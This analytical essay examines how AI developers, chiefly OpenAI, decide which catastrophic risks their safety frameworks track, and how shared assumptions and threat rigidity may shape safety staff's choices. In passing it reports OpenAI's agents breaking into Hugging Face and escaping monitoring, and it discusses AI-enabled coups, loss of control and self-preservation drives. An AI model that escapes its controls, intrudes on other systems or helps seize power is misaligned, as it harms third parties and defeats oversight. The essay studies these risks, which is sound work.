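Some widely discussed harms meet one or two of the criteria easily and fail others. A strict reading of OpenAI's rules gives roughly these results:

| Case | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass persuasion | Changes of opinion, yes; later harm, hardly | Only if it leads to deaths or huge losses | Yes, on cost and scale | Usually not |
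| Concentration of political power | Hardly | Not if it is bloodless | Probably | Possibly irremediable |
| Slow social harm | Mostly after release | Possibly, in total | Partly | No |
| Chatbot use linked to self-harm | The model's replies, yes; deaths caused, hardly | Only if cases are added up | Partly | Each death, but not the continuing toll |

All four risks are plausible in the sense that someone can describe a causal path to them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes one for concentration of power. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might be able to seize power without them. The group might include leaders of an AI company, who would have access to its best models before anyone else.

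A successful coup of this kind might be close to irremediable, because the people who would normally reverse it would no longer be able to. But it would fall outside OpenAI's definition of severe harm if nobody died and the economy kept growing. The risk is also hard to test for. Testers could check whether a model will help someone plan a coup, but the danger depends more on who controls the model than on what it can do.

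Slow social harm is a loose label for effects such as people losing skills they no longer practise, or coming to distrust everything they read. As with the gradual loss of control that Chin describes, there may be no attacker and no single event. The total harm could be enormous. Measuring it would take years of comparing people who use AI heavily with people who don't, so a test before release could detect little of it. The time criterion makes most sense for this kind of harm, provided that someone measures it after release.

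Whether self-harm counts as a severe risk depends largely on whether a developer judges each incident separately or adds up the harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people. If, purely for illustration, the chatbot's replies led to the death of one in every 500 of them, 2,400 people would die, enough to count as severe if OpenAI added up the deaths. The true effect is unknown, and the replies could instead prevent deaths, since a good reply may lead someone to get help.

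OpenAI's written definition of severe harm leaves open whether the deaths must come from one event. The company deals with harm spread across separate events outside the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety* news page, for example, lists a community safety report with new protections for teenagers from October 2026. A risk outside the framework may therefore still get plenty of work, but it has no threshold at which OpenAI has promised to hold back a model.

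### Persuasion at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four domains in its trial framework. A model would reach the Critical threshold if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion, the second of four levels, after tests on political topics in which the model's text was more persuasive than professional human writing in three of twelve comparisons.

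OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. It explained that it already prohibited the use of its products to manipulate political views, that it investigated influence operations, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It also said that persuasion risks didn't fit its criteria, pointing in particular to its definition of severe harm, but it didn't go through the criteria one by one.

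When OpenAI decided that it could not study nuclear risks properly, it made them a Research Category and committed to developing the threat models further. It could have done the same with persuasion, but removed it from the framework, although it said it would continue to study its models' persuasive abilities. OpenAI had already run persuasion tests, so a complete inability to measure persuasion can't have been the reason. It may have reasonably doubted that changes of opinion in a test are good evidence of a risk of mass casualties.

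Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the new framework. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to autonomous replication and evasion of safeguards, while critics objected to the removal of persuasion. thezvi objected more generally, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. On this view, persuasion is one example of a risk left out because tracked risks must meet every criterion.

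Google DeepMind went in the opposite direction, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It covers models that could substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people, and that it would continue working on how to measure the risk. The EU's code of practice had named harmful manipulation as a risk two months earlier, so the law may also have influenced the decision.

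The companies' views are more similar than their lists of domains suggest. Google DeepMind also expected harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and counted on society's existing defences to help. But its framework has a capability level for staff to test against, whereas OpenAI relies on usage rules and on catching abuse after release. Monitoring may well be the better defence against an operator who uses a model to run ten thousand fake accounts, because the danger comes from the whole operation rather than any single message. But monitoring helps less against a model that is highly persuasive in ordinary private conversations, where there is no suspicious campaign to detect.

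Shanghai AI Laboratory's results suggest that tests before release are feasible. Its researchers included persuasion and manipulation among their seven areas and put most models in their middle, "yellow" zone because the models influenced people effectively. Such tests can't yet establish how much influence in an experiment would correspond to severe harm in a country.

A year after removing persuasion, OpenAI brought it back in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal duties. The framework lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattack, CBRN weapons and loss of control. It defines three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, for which OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The law led OpenAI to name this risk, but OpenAI apparently hasn't changed its view that monitoring after release may address such risks better than testing models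 beforehand.

### Categories fixed by law

The EU and California now define some risks that large developers must address even if those risks don't meet the company's own criteria. Their definitions differ considerably.

| Source | How much harm | What kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Immediately felt or irremediable |
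| California's Senate Bill 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | A single incident of a listed type |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | No fixed number; a significant impact on the EU market | Wide reach, or harm to health, safety, rights or society that can spread at scale |

An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people would be well above California's threshold but well below OpenAI's. OpenAI's threshold for financial damage is at least 100 times California's.

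Under California's law, an incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. The clause on cyberattacks would not cover an attack that a human hacker closely supervised, even if the model did nearly all the work. The list also omits persuasion, and the requirement of a single incident excludes slow harm, much as OpenAI's time criterion does.

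The EU's definition is wide enough to cover all four hard cases, at least in principle, because it includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, makes the definition more specific. Signatories must always assess four risks (CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation) and also look for others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

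According to the extract that METR quotes, the tiers that signatories define for each systemic risk must be measurable, and at least one must be a level that the model has not reached. OpenAI's public document has no such tiers for manipulation. It is a summary, so a fuller version may contain them, but the public has no threshold by which to judge OpenAI's models on this risk.

Fixed legal categories have an advantage over company criteria because a developer can't drop one when it becomes inconvenient. But they date quickly, since a legislature can only list the dangers it knows about, and a company that has assessed every item on the list may feel it has done its duty. The EU's requirement to look for other risks is meant to prevent this, though its success depends on how hard companies look.

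### How the frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

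| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with the best practice of all peers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Of the parts scored, risk identification bears most on the choice of domains and has the lowest median. Most developers scored close to zero on commitments to find previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrated on predefined categories and described no process for detecting new ones. All twelve developers scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without measurable conditions.

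The assessors based these percentages on what companies had written down, which may differ from what staff do. They used some judgement, but they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. A company could therefore raise its score by describing a search for unknown risks that never finds any, while another could miss out on credit for an excellent process it didn't mention. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, so its 34% no longer describes the current one. The scores are better evidence of what outsiders can hold a company to than of how safe its models are.

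The assessment also asks developers to publish the risk models they considered but did not prioritise. A framework normally lists only the risks the developer chose to track, so publishing the others would help outsiders tell whether the company examined and rejected a missing risk or never thought of it. OpenAI's paragraph on persuasion only partly does this, because it gives reasons but not the scenarios OpenAI considered or how likely it thought they were. Developers may have good reason to keep some rejected scenarios secret, since a list of unguarded routes to a biological weapon might help an attacker, but this concern is much weaker for slow social harm.

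### Should a risk have to be testable?

Casper and colleagues argue that a high bar for evidence leads people to neglect harms that are hard to measure or have no precedent. Their argument is about regulation, but much of it applies to a company choosing which risks to track. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. That record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. A record of harmless releases could mislead an AI developer in the same way.

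They also quote people who disagree. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, say there are no past data for calibrating predictions of catastrophe from very advanced AI. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors accept that policy has to deal with uncertain risks, but want a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues point out that five of those seventeen authors had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. The undisclosed affiliations are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

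A safety team's best argument for requiring that a risk be testable is practical, because a release decision needs evidence that could count for or against release. If no test result would distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, a rule against that danger would block every model or none. Staff who spend months on a danger they can't test also have less time for those they can.

The criticism that relying on evidence favours harms with precedents applies only partly to OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI tracks the risks of an AI-assisted pandemic and of AI improving itself out of human control, though neither has happened. It also notes that net new risks may require significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. The criteria favour harms that depend on a skill a model can show in a test, such as writing an exploit or fixing a laboratory protocol, over harms that depend on how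 millions of people respond to a model or on who controls it, however many precedents the latter have.

Developers also treat missing evidence inconsistently. OpenAI may add safeguards when it is uncertain about a dangerous ability in a tracked domain. But a danger that nobody can measure well enough to track stays off the list, so uncertainty about it doesn't automatically lead to precautions.

A risk can deserve some of a safety team's budget even if nobody can test for it yet. Suppose danger A has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a good test would let the team halve that chance, a gain of 0.5 percentage points. Danger B has a 3% chance and no test. Monitoring after release would cut B's chance by a tenth, or 0.3 points. Research with a one-in-four chance of producing a test that halves B's chance would be worth about 0.38 points on average. If all three options cost the same,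 the team should test for A first, but it would be wrong to spend nothing on B. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true figures for real dangers.

OpenAI's Research Categories are meant for dangers like B, but a danger can arrive before the research is finished. Long-range autonomy was still a Research Category when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The following month, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and internal use in which models had access to tools. OpenAI now wants an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", with safeguards throughout training as well as at release. Tracking long-range autonomy from the start might not have prevented the break-in,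 since the agents got out even though cyberattack was already a tracked domain.

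## Where safety staff get their shared assumptions about danger

A developer can apply its criteria to a risk only after someone on its staff finds the risk plausible enough to propose. That judgment depends partly on what people have read and whom they argue with, and many people who work on AI safety have read the same authors and argued with each other for years. If they also share blind spots, a company could apply its criteria carefully to an incomplete list of risks.

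### Routes into the field

Much of the research on catastrophic AI risk developed outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research, which tries to make AI systems follow human values, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) 25 years ago. Most academics considered the subject fringe until recently, so the people who took it seriously set up their own training programmes, funders and places to publish.

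Many people who want to join the field apply to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Applications have grown about twentyfold in three years, and a place is now nearly as hard to win as one at Harvard. Mentors teach research skills, and newcomers also learn from their choice of projects which dangers are worth several months' work. Many programmes like it depend on a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. The best known of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer, a publication that nonetheless criticises the field's insularity.

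Companies both recruit from this community and influence it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed a surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how models work internally) to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

Researchers often publish first on LessWrong, a web forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where they get quick and detailed criticism. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough. This rule keeps out poor work, but it probably also keeps out some good work that members find unfamiliar.

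Hiring can narrow the range of views further. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on people he already knew. After three people left a research organisation for work that would speed up AI, casebash, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that employers should be more careful about whether recruits share their aims. Neither example shows how OpenAI or Anthropic hires. An organisation worried about a danger has an understandable reason to avoid training people who might add to it, but doing so leaves it with fewer staff who doubt the danger.

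Forecasts and prizes can pass on assumptions too. A forecast such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass humans, gives its readers the same sequence of events to argue about. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity that collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. Another contest that year offered $20,000 in prizes for short arguments that AI safety matters. The funders of both contests signalled that AI risk was worth entrants' time, even though the first rewarded disagreement with the funder's views.

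### Ahmed's study of the community

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined the field's epistemic culture, meaning the practices by which it decides what counts as knowledge. They analysed four "sites" where they thought this happened: online community-building (including career advice and web forums), forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

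Researchers concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". Its members took ideas from effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. They brought those ideas to the technology companies, universities and policy organisations they joined.

The study describes what the community does and publishes. It doesn't estimate how many of a company's safety staff came through these routes, or compare their beliefs with those of colleagues who didn't. It is therefore good evidence that shared ideas are available to staff and that people actively promote them, but it can't show that a biologist on a safety team holds those ideas or that the ideas have changed a threat model. Ahmed and her colleagues also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so it is hard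 to say how unusual this one is, since economists, for example, also have favourite journals, funders and prizes.

A talk announcement from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, mentions a second study, then in progress, of alignment researchers' working practices. That study would address more directly how people act on their beliefs at work.

### What researchers say they believe

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about a tenth of the 1,090 emailed. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. People who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that humans could always switch them off and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Field called this the "controllable tool" view of AI. In the contrasting "uncontrollable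 agent" view, advanced systems would develop a drive to preserve themselves, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

| Statement (average rating) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
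| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Safety researchers were much more worried than the others and much less confident in the off switch, but only slightly more likely to expect self-preservation drives.

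The averages for safety researchers probably come from only seven people, since the group made up 9.3% of the sample and every average is a multiple of one-seventh. Most of them came from one Cambridge fellowship, ERA, which also funded the survey. They would probably agree with each other even if safety researchers elsewhere did not. The "tool" and "agent" views are also clusters of beliefs, and Field didn't show that people divide into two camps. Academics' averages on these five statements all fall between 2.9 and 3.4, so many academics may have had no strong view.

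Field also found that people who knew less about the safety literature tended to worry less, and suggested that unfamiliarity might explain some of the scepticism. 63% of respondents had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. But the correlation between knowing this concept and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity with it accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Scepticism could also cause unfamiliarity, since people who find a worry unconvincing have little reason to read about it.

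To test whether arguments changed minds, Field gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. None had a clear effect on opinions, but only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), by contrast, 89 people at a Harvard event raised their average estimate of existential risk from 50.5% to 56.9%. They had chosen to attend and were already very worried, and there was no comparison group. Both results would make sense if the field mostly attracts people who are already concerned, but neither is strong evidence of what months in a training programme would do.

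Only one of these studies reached more than a few staff at the largest developers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

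The company researchers mostly thought gradual improvements would lead to automated AI research, while academics more often expected fundamental obstacles. All the participants at frontier companies said their colleagues discussed the subject regularly, and one praised company leaders for encouraging it. Academics described a culture in which people show competence by criticising, and a PhD student said raising such scenarios could make you look like a crackpot. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies need to impress investors.

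Participants at companies also said that "deep believers" leave universities to join frontier developers. If this is common, some of the difference in views between companies and universities comes from who joins the companies rather than from working there. But one former company researcher explained the difference another way, saying that people inside had watched AI overcome a series of obstacles that others had said would stop it.

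Safety staff can also come to share assumptions by relying on the same measure. In four interviews, participants brought up METR's "time horizon" without being asked about it. It is the length of task that an AI agent can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. One company researcher planned on the assumption that it doubles every four months. At that rate, an agent that can handle tasks of one to two hours would handle tasks of roughly a working week after five doublings, or 20 months. This is a sensible use of the data, but if the trend is misleading, everyone who plans by it will be wrong in the same direction. The interviewers did ask about *AI 2027*, so participants' discussion of it is weak evidence of its influence.

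Field and colleagues report that participants generally thought their colleagues agreed with them. This is weak evidence of actual agreement, because people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions. The seven company researchers didn't all agree. One expected gradual, observable change rather than a sudden breakthrough, while another thought any fixed threshold would look silly in hindsight. All seven were research scientists, but Field and colleagues don't report how many worked on safety. One person developed the categories for coding the transcripts, and MATS funded the work.

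*Big Picture AI Safety*, based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, found the field more divided than outsiders might think. Seven experts at least partly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI takes over the world, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Some complained that the field was too insular and lacked independent thought.

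Not every participant discussed every question, so the remaining eight did not necessarily reject the takeover story. All 17 accepted to some extent that AI could be an existential risk, so the sample leaves out the deepest disagreement, which is over whether that risk exists at all. It also missed some of the field's most pessimistic people, because nobody from MIRI was available.

### From similar backgrounds to similar omissions

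The argument that a shared background causes gaps in threat models has four premises:

1. Safety staff at AI developers come from similar backgrounds.
2. People from similar backgrounds have similar ideas about how AI could cause a catastrophe.
3. People with similar ideas overlook the same dangers.
4. Nothing else in the company's process brings those dangers back in.

If all four hold, a developer's threat models will omit dangers that a more varied staff would have caught.

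Nobody has published a count of safety staff by training, previous employer or funder that would settle the first premise. The programmes, forums and social ties make it plausible for people who work on loss of control, but safety teams also need biologists and security engineers, most of whom trained elsewhere. Critics often raise demographics as well. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, report the complaint that the alignment community consists mainly of highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds. They call the usual picture of two opposed camps, one worried about present harms and the other about extinction, a caricature, because people disagree along many lines that cut across those camps.

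Their objection also bears on the second premise, as do the 17 interviews. People can share a general worry and still have different events in mind. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes much higher. Of two people who both say 10%, one might be thinking of a rogue model and the other of a war between states. More than 1,300 employees signed a July letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026), but they didn't have to agree on a threat model to sign it.

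The third premise is true to some extent almost by definition, and even partial similarity can matter. Suppose five people review a list of threats, and each has a 60% chance of overlooking a particular danger. All five will overlook it about 8% of the time if they think independently, and 60% of the time if they think exactly alike. If they think alike in half of all cases and independently in the rest, the figure is 34%, more than four times the rate for independent reviewers.

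The range of views in the interviews doesn't prove that the field has no common blind spots, because people can disagree about one risk while all overlooking another. A team could argue for months about whether automated AI research will arrive in 2027 or 2035 without anybody mentioning mass persuasion.

The best evidence against the argument is that people in the field have thought of dangers that the frameworks omit. Some of the 17 experts worried about extreme inequality, the gradual disempowerment of humans, or a collapse of institutions. Power concentration came up in six of the 25 transcripts from the 2025 interviews, and a former company researcher was particularly concerned about it. So it's unlikely that all twelve frameworks omit power concentration because nobody thought of it. The selection criteria are a simpler explanation, since they would exclude this danger even if all staff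 believed in it.

Shared assumptions may better explain why developers include some risks than why they leave others out. Staff who consider automated AI research one of the most urgent risks would readily accept even a vague account of how AI self-improvement could lead to severe harm, such as the one OpenAI gives. But OpenAI is also trying to build systems that automate AI research, and that alone would give a careful company reason to monitor them.

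On the fourth premise, something else does sometimes bring a danger back into consideration, but at OpenAI it took an outside law to do this for manipulation.

### Shared belief or shared evidence

Company staff might agree about the risks because they have seen the same evidence. They use unreleased models, read internal test results and may notice a new ability months before academics do. Agreement formed this way is not a bias if the shared conclusion is correct.

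The former company researcher's account of failed objections supports this reply, as do some later events. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement in November 2026, a little over a year after the interviews. The rating counts in favour of the company researchers who had seen a clear path towards automated AI research, although a model rated High is still far from doing all of that research without people.

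Shared evidence alone doesn't usually produce agreement. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorted the premises of arguments about existential risk by type and identified the root disagreements, where opposing arguments diverged. Factual claims made up 39% of all premises but only 19% of root disagreements. Causal claims made up 29% of premises and 40% of root disagreements, while forecasts made up 11% and 26%. If people can accept the same facts and still disagree about causes, a team that agrees about causes probably has more in common than its data.

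Comparing recruits' views before and after they join would help to separate these explanations. If new recruits already held the company's view on their first day, selection would explain most of the agreement. If sceptical recruits changed their minds after seeing test results, evidence would be a better explanation, especially if the results also convinced outsiders. If they changed their minds without seeing anything new, the likely cause would be their colleagues. Field and colleagues found mixed views among the four former company researchers about how clear the path was, but single interviews with four people can't show which of these happened.

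### What the field counts as AI safety

People may know about a danger and still regard it as outside their field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, distinguish the concept people think they are using (the manifest concept) from the one that guides their decisions (the operative concept). Many AI safety researchers would probably agree that the field covers any research aimed at preventing harm from AI. In practice, they often treat work on bias, privacy, misinformation or the private concentration of power as marginal, and talk about safety mainly in terms of catastrophes from future systems.

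This boundary affects what researchers read, whom they work with and whom governments invite as experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field should adopt the broad definition in practice and judge every effort to reduce harm on its merits. Their evidence concerns researchers and organisations across the field, and a company might reasonably assign bioweapons risks to one team and privacy to another. This division becomes a problem when no team covers a danger, or when only one team can delay a release.

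The field could also change how it checks its claims. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of eight principles, with a scoring system that journals, funders and companies could use. One principle is independent verification, and another is that researchers should keep a structured record of what they are uncertain about. The code has four levels of disclosure to protect dangerous or commercially sensitive details.

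In a pilot, Navaie checked ten alignment papers. Nine discussed uncertainty or remaining risks, but none of the ten cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie was the only coder. The test is also a little unfair to new papers, because nobody has had time to replicate them, though their authors could have commissioned an audit.

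Independent checks would help if staff with similar views were too easily convinced by each other's results. They would be less help in finding dangers the company left out, because a reviewer who verifies a claim about bioweapons has no particular reason to ask why the company made no claim about persuasion, and a reviewer from the same community might not think to ask.

### What nobody has measured inside a developer

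No published study appears to have measured groupthink, threat rigidity or mental models among safety staff at an AI developer. Any claim that one of these caused a particular omission is therefore inferred from other organisations, public documents or what a few employees have said.

*Organization Matters* (2025) is probably the most relevant study. It is a qualitative study of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and it describes three organisational dynamics that make the practice rigid. It also found that red teams do essential work but are often marginalised within their organisations, which could lead a company to miss a warning. The theory of threat rigidity predicts that people take in less information when threatened, but practitioners' accounts can't establish whether that happened.

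Large surveys of experts include few people from the companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts from around the world, but only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company. Surveys of the companies themselves cover policies and practices. The questionnaire in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has 34 questions under headings such as whistleblowing, testing before release, internal use of models, and safety teams. None of the headings is about what staff believe.

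Published research by company staff is weak evidence of what they believe, because the company decides what they may publish. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. A team could therefore publish papers with much the same message even if its members had very different opinions.

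AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, is running an anonymous survey of employees at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey asks about their concerns and how their companies manage risk, and AIWI has promised a report. AIWI says it won't compare companies, so the results may show what worries staff but not whether people at one developer think more alike than people at another.

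## Threat rigidity: why organisations under threat fall back on familiar responses

Any case for expecting threat rigidity at an AI developer has to rest on research on other people and organisations. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that a threat to vital interests restricts information, because people attend to less and use fewer sources. It also concentrates control in fewer hands, usually higher up the hierarchy. Both effects push people towards the response they have learned best, whether or not it suits the situation.

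### One effect at three levels

The theory applies to individuals, groups and whole organisations. Most of the evidence on individuals came from experiments in the 1940s and 1950s. In one of them, the psychologist Emory Cowen gave people puzzles that involved measuring out an amount of water using three jars. The first few puzzles could all be solved by the same long method, while later ones could also be solved by a short one. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units, for example, you can get 20 units by filling the second jar, then pouring from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. But it is quicker to fill the first jar and pour from it to fill the third once. People under stress were more likely to stick to the long method, which still gave the right answer and so gave them no reason to look for a better one.

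If members of a group blame a threat on something outside the group and believe they can win, Staw and colleagues expect them to unite behind their leaders and put pressure on anyone who disagrees. If they blame the group's own failings, or expect to lose, Staw and colleagues expect leaders to lose support, dissent to grow and control to loosen, though people who cite the theory often forget this prediction.

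The evidence on organisations included studies of governments in international crises and universities short of money. Staw and his co-authors collected no new data, and they acknowledged that "threat" and "control" had overlapping but different meanings across the studies they reviewed. A student worried about failing a test and a university losing its funding are both under threat in some sense, but they needn't react in the same way for the same reasons. The parallel between the three levels is plausible, but the review alone couldn't confirm it.

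The theory also doesn't treat rigidity as a fault in itself. A company that has survived five price wars probably knows what to do in the sixth, and it would waste time reconsidering everything. Rigidity becomes dangerous when conditions have changed so much that past experience no longer applies. Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede (2009), in *Reexamining threat rigidity*, argue that emergency services can reduce rigidity with methods such as crew resource management, which airlines use to train crews to share information and question each other's decisions.

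### Two meanings of "threat"

Amabile and Conti (1999) define a threat in this theory as an external event or circumstance that people expect to harm their own vital interests. For an AI developer, that could be a rival's better model, a lawsuit, a scandal or the loss of its best researchers. In a safety team's threat model, a threat is a hazard to other people, such as a novice making a pathogen. A rival's price cut can threaten a company without endangering anyone, while a hazardous model may not threaten the company's interests until someone discovers the hazard.

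Some events harm others and also threaten the developer itself. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they harmed another company and put OpenAI's reputation at risk. If OpenAI then tightened its controls, it could have been responding to the harm, the risk to its reputation, or both.

A threat to the company can affect how staff assess a hazard. Suppose a rival's release leaves a safety team with three weeks for work that normally takes eight. The team might reuse the previous model's threat model, leave out an outside biologist who was slow to reply last time, and send borderline results to a senior manager who hasn't seen the underlying data. Each choice would be defensible under the circumstances, but together they would make it easy to miss a hazard that the previous model didn't pose.

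A company may also face a familiar threat and an unfamiliar hazard at the same time. AI developers have years of experience with rivals' releases, and bringing forward their own next model may be a good commercial response. But if that model can do something dangerous that no earlier model could, the company can't use its experience of competition to judge the danger.

A study of bank lending shows another way an organisation's interests can distort a risk rating. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, found that banks could limit further lending to struggling borrowers by monitoring lenders more closely or putting someone else in charge of the decision. But some lenders avoided these measures by resisting a downgrade of the borrower's risk rating, and then increased their commitment to the borrower.

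A safety team's ratings also have consequences, since a High rating under OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release. Staff who fear that a delay will lose the company customers therefore have a reason to interpret an ambiguous result as below High. But OpenAI has sometimes rated models High as a precaution when the evidence was unclear. The bank study is also about avoiding intervention rather than threat rigidity, and its lenders may have fully understood the risk.

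Threats can also make a company exaggerate a hazard. After a scandal over cyberattacks, for example, a developer might test for them so heavily that it neglects to test for persuasion. Threat rigidity predicts that assessments will become narrower, but not necessarily more lenient.

### Prospect theory and the two kinds of loss

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, seems to predict the opposite of threat rigidity. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and take more risks when they face a loss. In one of their experiments, participants chose between a certain loss of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble's expected loss was larger, at 3,200, but 92% chose it. When the same amounts were gains, 80% of participants chose the certain 3,000, even though the gamble was then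 better on average.

A developer that is losing customers might gamble in the same way, by releasing a model on weaker evidence of safety than it normally accepts. Threat rigidity predicts instead that it would stick to its usual procedure.

In *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006) try to reconcile prospect theory with threat rigidity by distinguishing two kinds of threat. People often respond to a loss of resources, such as money, by taking risks. When they lose control, meaning that they no longer understand how their actions affect what happens to them, they fall back on established practices to regain some of it. Threat rigidity concerns situations in which nobody knows the odds, unlike Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, where participants knew them.

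Managers do seem to distinguish between these two dimensions, although the two often go together. In earlier studies that George and colleagues review, managers' ratings of an event on the two dimensions had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.56, so one rating accounted for only 25% to 31% of the variation in the other.

Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001), in *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, tested this distinction. They compared a model in which threats and opportunities lead directly to particular actions with one in which an organisation's characteristics also affect its response. Threats had the predicted effects, both directly and in combination with those characteristics, but opportunities did not. We therefore can't assume that a company behaves in the opposite way when things are going well.

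This is fairly good support for separating the two kinds of threat, but Chattopadhyay also helped write the theoretical paper, so the evidence isn't independent of the theory. The distinction can also make the theories too easy to defend, because someone can say afterwards that a company took a risk because it feared losing resources, or played safe because it feared losing control. To test the theories fairly, researchers have to establish which loss the managers feared before looking at what they did.

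When managers can't tell which kind of threat they face, George and her co-authors expect their substantive and symbolic actions to diverge. An AI developer might publish a conventional safety framework while changing its testing a great deal, or announce bold reforms and carry on as before. Outsiders who see only the documents could easily misjudge how much the developer has changed.

### Spending more without working differently

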